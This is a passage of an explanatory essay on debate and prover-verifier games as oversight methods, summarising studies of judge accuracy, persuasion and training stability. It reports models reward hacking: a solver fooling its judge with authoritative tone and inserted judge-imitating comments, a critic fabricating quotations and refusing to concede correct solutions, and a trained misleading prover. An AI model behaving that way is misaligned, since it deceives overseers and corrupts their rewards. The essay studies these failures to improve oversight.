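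A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be true is unstable. Suppose every step is true and the estimator gives each a probability of 99.9%. Each estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, which leaves the prover almost nothing to attack. But if the errors are independent, the estimates imply only a 37% chance that the whole chain holds ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$). A program with many overlapping tests is more stable, because it probably works even if one or two tests are unreliable.

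The protocol rejects a claim, even a true one, when the only available arguments for it are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it errs on the side of safety, and because a prover that loses with unstable arguments has a reason to look for a stable one. But some true claims may have no stable argument, and a system trained this way gets no reward for making those claims.

These theorems concern the first requirement. Guan and Hou (2026) tested the second in *When Debate Fails* by training language models to play the prover and the estimator. The models answered questions about passages several thousand words long. A larger model judged the final subclaims, and the estimator learned to match its verdicts. The prover learned by reinforcement from how each debate unfolded. The players settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful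 information, and they did not become more truthful.

Guan and Hou conclude that gradient-based training may not find a good equilibrium even if one exists, and that small scale is not the only reason for the failure in their experiment. This can happen, as the three-behaviour example showed for a single agent, but Guan and Hou's evidence for it is weak. They started from a model with only 1 billion parameters and trained for at most 100 iterations, and the untrained estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability. We can't tell from this experiment whether larger models would fail too.

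### Helpful and misleading provers

Prover-verifier games train the model that checks solutions as well as the model that writes them. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) applied the idea to school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly, and a misleading prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly. The verifier then trains on both provers' solutions, and the cycle repeats. The helpful prover's best strategy should be to write solutions that are correct and easy to check, because training on the misleading prover's solutions makes the verifier discount anything that is easy to fake.

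OpenAI developed this method after finding that people with little time made nearly twice as many errors when they checked solutions from a model heavily optimised for correct answers. With the new method, people became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although the small model was the only verifier during training. But they became worse at checking the misleading prover's solutions, so the game also produces a model that is good at misleading people, which developers have to avoid deploying.

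Solutions that are easier to check have tended to be less accurate, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss by dividing the work between two models. The first, which is no longer trained, solves the problem, and the second learns to translate the solution into a form that the verifier can check. The translations became easier to follow without any loss of accuracy. This judgement of legibility is qualitative, since nobody has yet measured how much the translations help people.

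The original game also requires knowing which training solutions are correct. It can therefore make a known kind of correctness easier to check, but it does not yet provide a score for tasks that lack one.

### What models learn when they train by debate

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses two easily confused measures of a debater's improvement. The win rate is how often the debater persuades the judge, averaged over both sides of each question. Judge accuracy is how often the judge picks the correct answer when two copies of the debater argue. Training rewards winning, in the hope that judge accuracy will rise too. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first experiment in which it did, using questions about a text.

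*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini model to solve hard mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model judged the solutions, and its verdict was the reward. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model that wrote the solutions also learned to act as a critic, and the critic earned the share of the judge's votes that the solution did not get. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

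In the baseline, which had no critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. It used an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed, and inserted comments that imitated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy. The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

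Debate training raises peak accuracy only slightly. Its lasting accuracy matters more, because developers cannot tell when to stop training if nobody knows the correct answers. Part of the delay in hacking may not be due to debate itself, since debate training used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and spent half of each batch on the critic.

The critic did not become honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped but also quibbled about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge,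 though the solver used bold type and capital letters in its replies.

In the original proposal, both debaters may give the same answer. But Kenton and colleagues' critic must always oppose the solution, so it gains nothing from honesty when the solution is correct. The game rewarded the intended trait, honesty, only in the solver's role. This may be enough if developers use only the solver, but the solver and the critic are the same network, and nobody has measured whether habits learned as the critic affect the network's other behaviour.

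The result also depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to fool the judge by default, unless the rules restrict them. They saw no clear cycling of the kind that occurs in coevolution.

### The judge's verdict is a proxy

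Debate can catch some errors that an adversarial choice of tests cannot. In a debate about GenProg's "repaired" sorting program, for example, an opponent could tell the judge that the program always returned an empty list. But debaters still earn reward for convincing the judge rather than for being right, so the judge's verdict is another proxy.

A large study of persuasion gives reason to doubt human judges. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a British policy question by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than these debaters did.

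The AI systems' advantage seems to come from giving more information. They wrote 294 words per message on average and the debaters 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

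These people were giving opinions on policy and had not been asked to decide what was true. The effects had also mostly faded when the researchers contacted them again months later, but that would not help in training, because a judge's verdict becomes a reward straight away.

Defenders of debate can reply that these conversations had no opponent. A persuader can make false claims without penalty if nobody challenges them, but in a debate the other side gains by exposing them. Both debaters would also be equally skilled, so persuasive ability alone would favour neither.

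Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both debate and one-sided argument. People first chose between two statements about an unfamiliar topic in science or technology, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief about it. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Others saw a single copy argue for one statement, which might be the false one, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

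This supports the defenders' reply, although people were still wrong in more than four cases out of ten, compared with five if they had guessed. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. The debaters had not trained against these judges, so the study does not show how well people would judge arguments optimised to persuade them.

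Some direct evidence supports the claim that lying is harder. *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed. However, their arguments against their beliefs were sometimes more elaborate and of higher quality, which could mislead a judge who rewards polish.

A simple calculation shows how opposition and the quality of the judge work together. Let $v$ be the chance that a false argument convinces a judge when nobody opposes it, $e$ the chance that an opponent finds the flaw, and $j$ the chance that the judge recognises the flaw once the opponent has shown it. The liar then wins with probability

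$$v(1-ej).$$

Suppose a lie convinces the judge 90% of the time when unchallenged ($v = 0.9$), and the opponent finds its flaw 80% of the time ($e = 0.8$). If the judge accepts a valid objection 90% of the time ($j = 0.9$), the liar wins 25% of debates. If the judge accepts one only 30% of the time ($j = 0.3$), the liar wins 68%. An honest debater whose true answer is hard to believe might win 60%, so lying would win more often than honesty whenever $j$ is below about 0.42, even though the opponent usually finds the flaw. The calculation omits false objections like those made by Kenton and colleagues' critic, which would make honest answers lose more often.

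Experiments with AI judges fit such a threshold. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on a single adviser only when the judge was capable enough. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. The two judges were about equally accurate before the debate, so capability is probably not all that matters.

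Designers can protect the judge by changing the rules. Word limits make it harder to win by saying more, but they also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges. Human panels with weighted votes reached 65.3% accuracy, up from 45.8% before the debate, but no kind of panel significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges. A panel can outvote a mistake that only a few members make, but a debater can still win by exploiting a mistake that most members share.
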